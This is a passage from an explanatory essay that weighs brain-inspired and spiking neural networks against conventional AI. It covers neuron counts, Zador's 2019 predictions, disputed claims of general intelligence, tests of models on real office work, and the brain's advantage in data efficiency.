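None of these systems has nearly as many neurons as a brain. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 can hold a conversation and write simple programs with roughly 100,000 times fewer units than a person has neurons. Leading models are larger, but their abilities also come from training, not from a brain-like number of neurons.

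This evidence counts against both the argument from scale and Zador's 2019 paper. Zador wrote that artificial networks could not match a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that only a machine built on the brain's design principles could match human abilities. That now looks wrong for language and mathematical reasoning. His examples from animal life, such as building a nest or stalking prey, have held up better.

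### Abilities still in dispute

Whether these models are generally intelligent remains controversial. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He pointed out that this definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. Even within his definition, he found the model uneven, with important gaps in many kinds of work.

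Tests on real office work support the more cautious view. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the same standards used for people. The best two models scored 65% on average. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard for an employee. Todd adds that AI has not yet greatly affected employment or the size of the economy.

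Shankar and colleagues, who favour brain-inspired AI, list the remaining gaps in conventional AI as embodiment (having and controlling a body), causal reasoning, memory, energy, interpretability and adaptability. Causal reasoning looks like a weaker example than it did when they wrote in 2025, since AI can now prove theorems and repair software, which both require careful reasoning about what follows from what. Physical skill and lasting memory are better examples. But a gap in conventional AI is a reason to try spiking networks only if there is some evidence that they can fill it. In the best direct comparison so far, which tested learning new objects one at a time, the spiking system did slightly worse than the conventional ones.

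The brain's clearest remaining advantage may be how little data it needs. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Children also learn from sight, touch and other people, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Zador attributes it to wiring that animals are born with, which prepares them to learn particular things quickly. If he is right, a spiking machine that started with random connections would lack this advantage, however many neurons it had.
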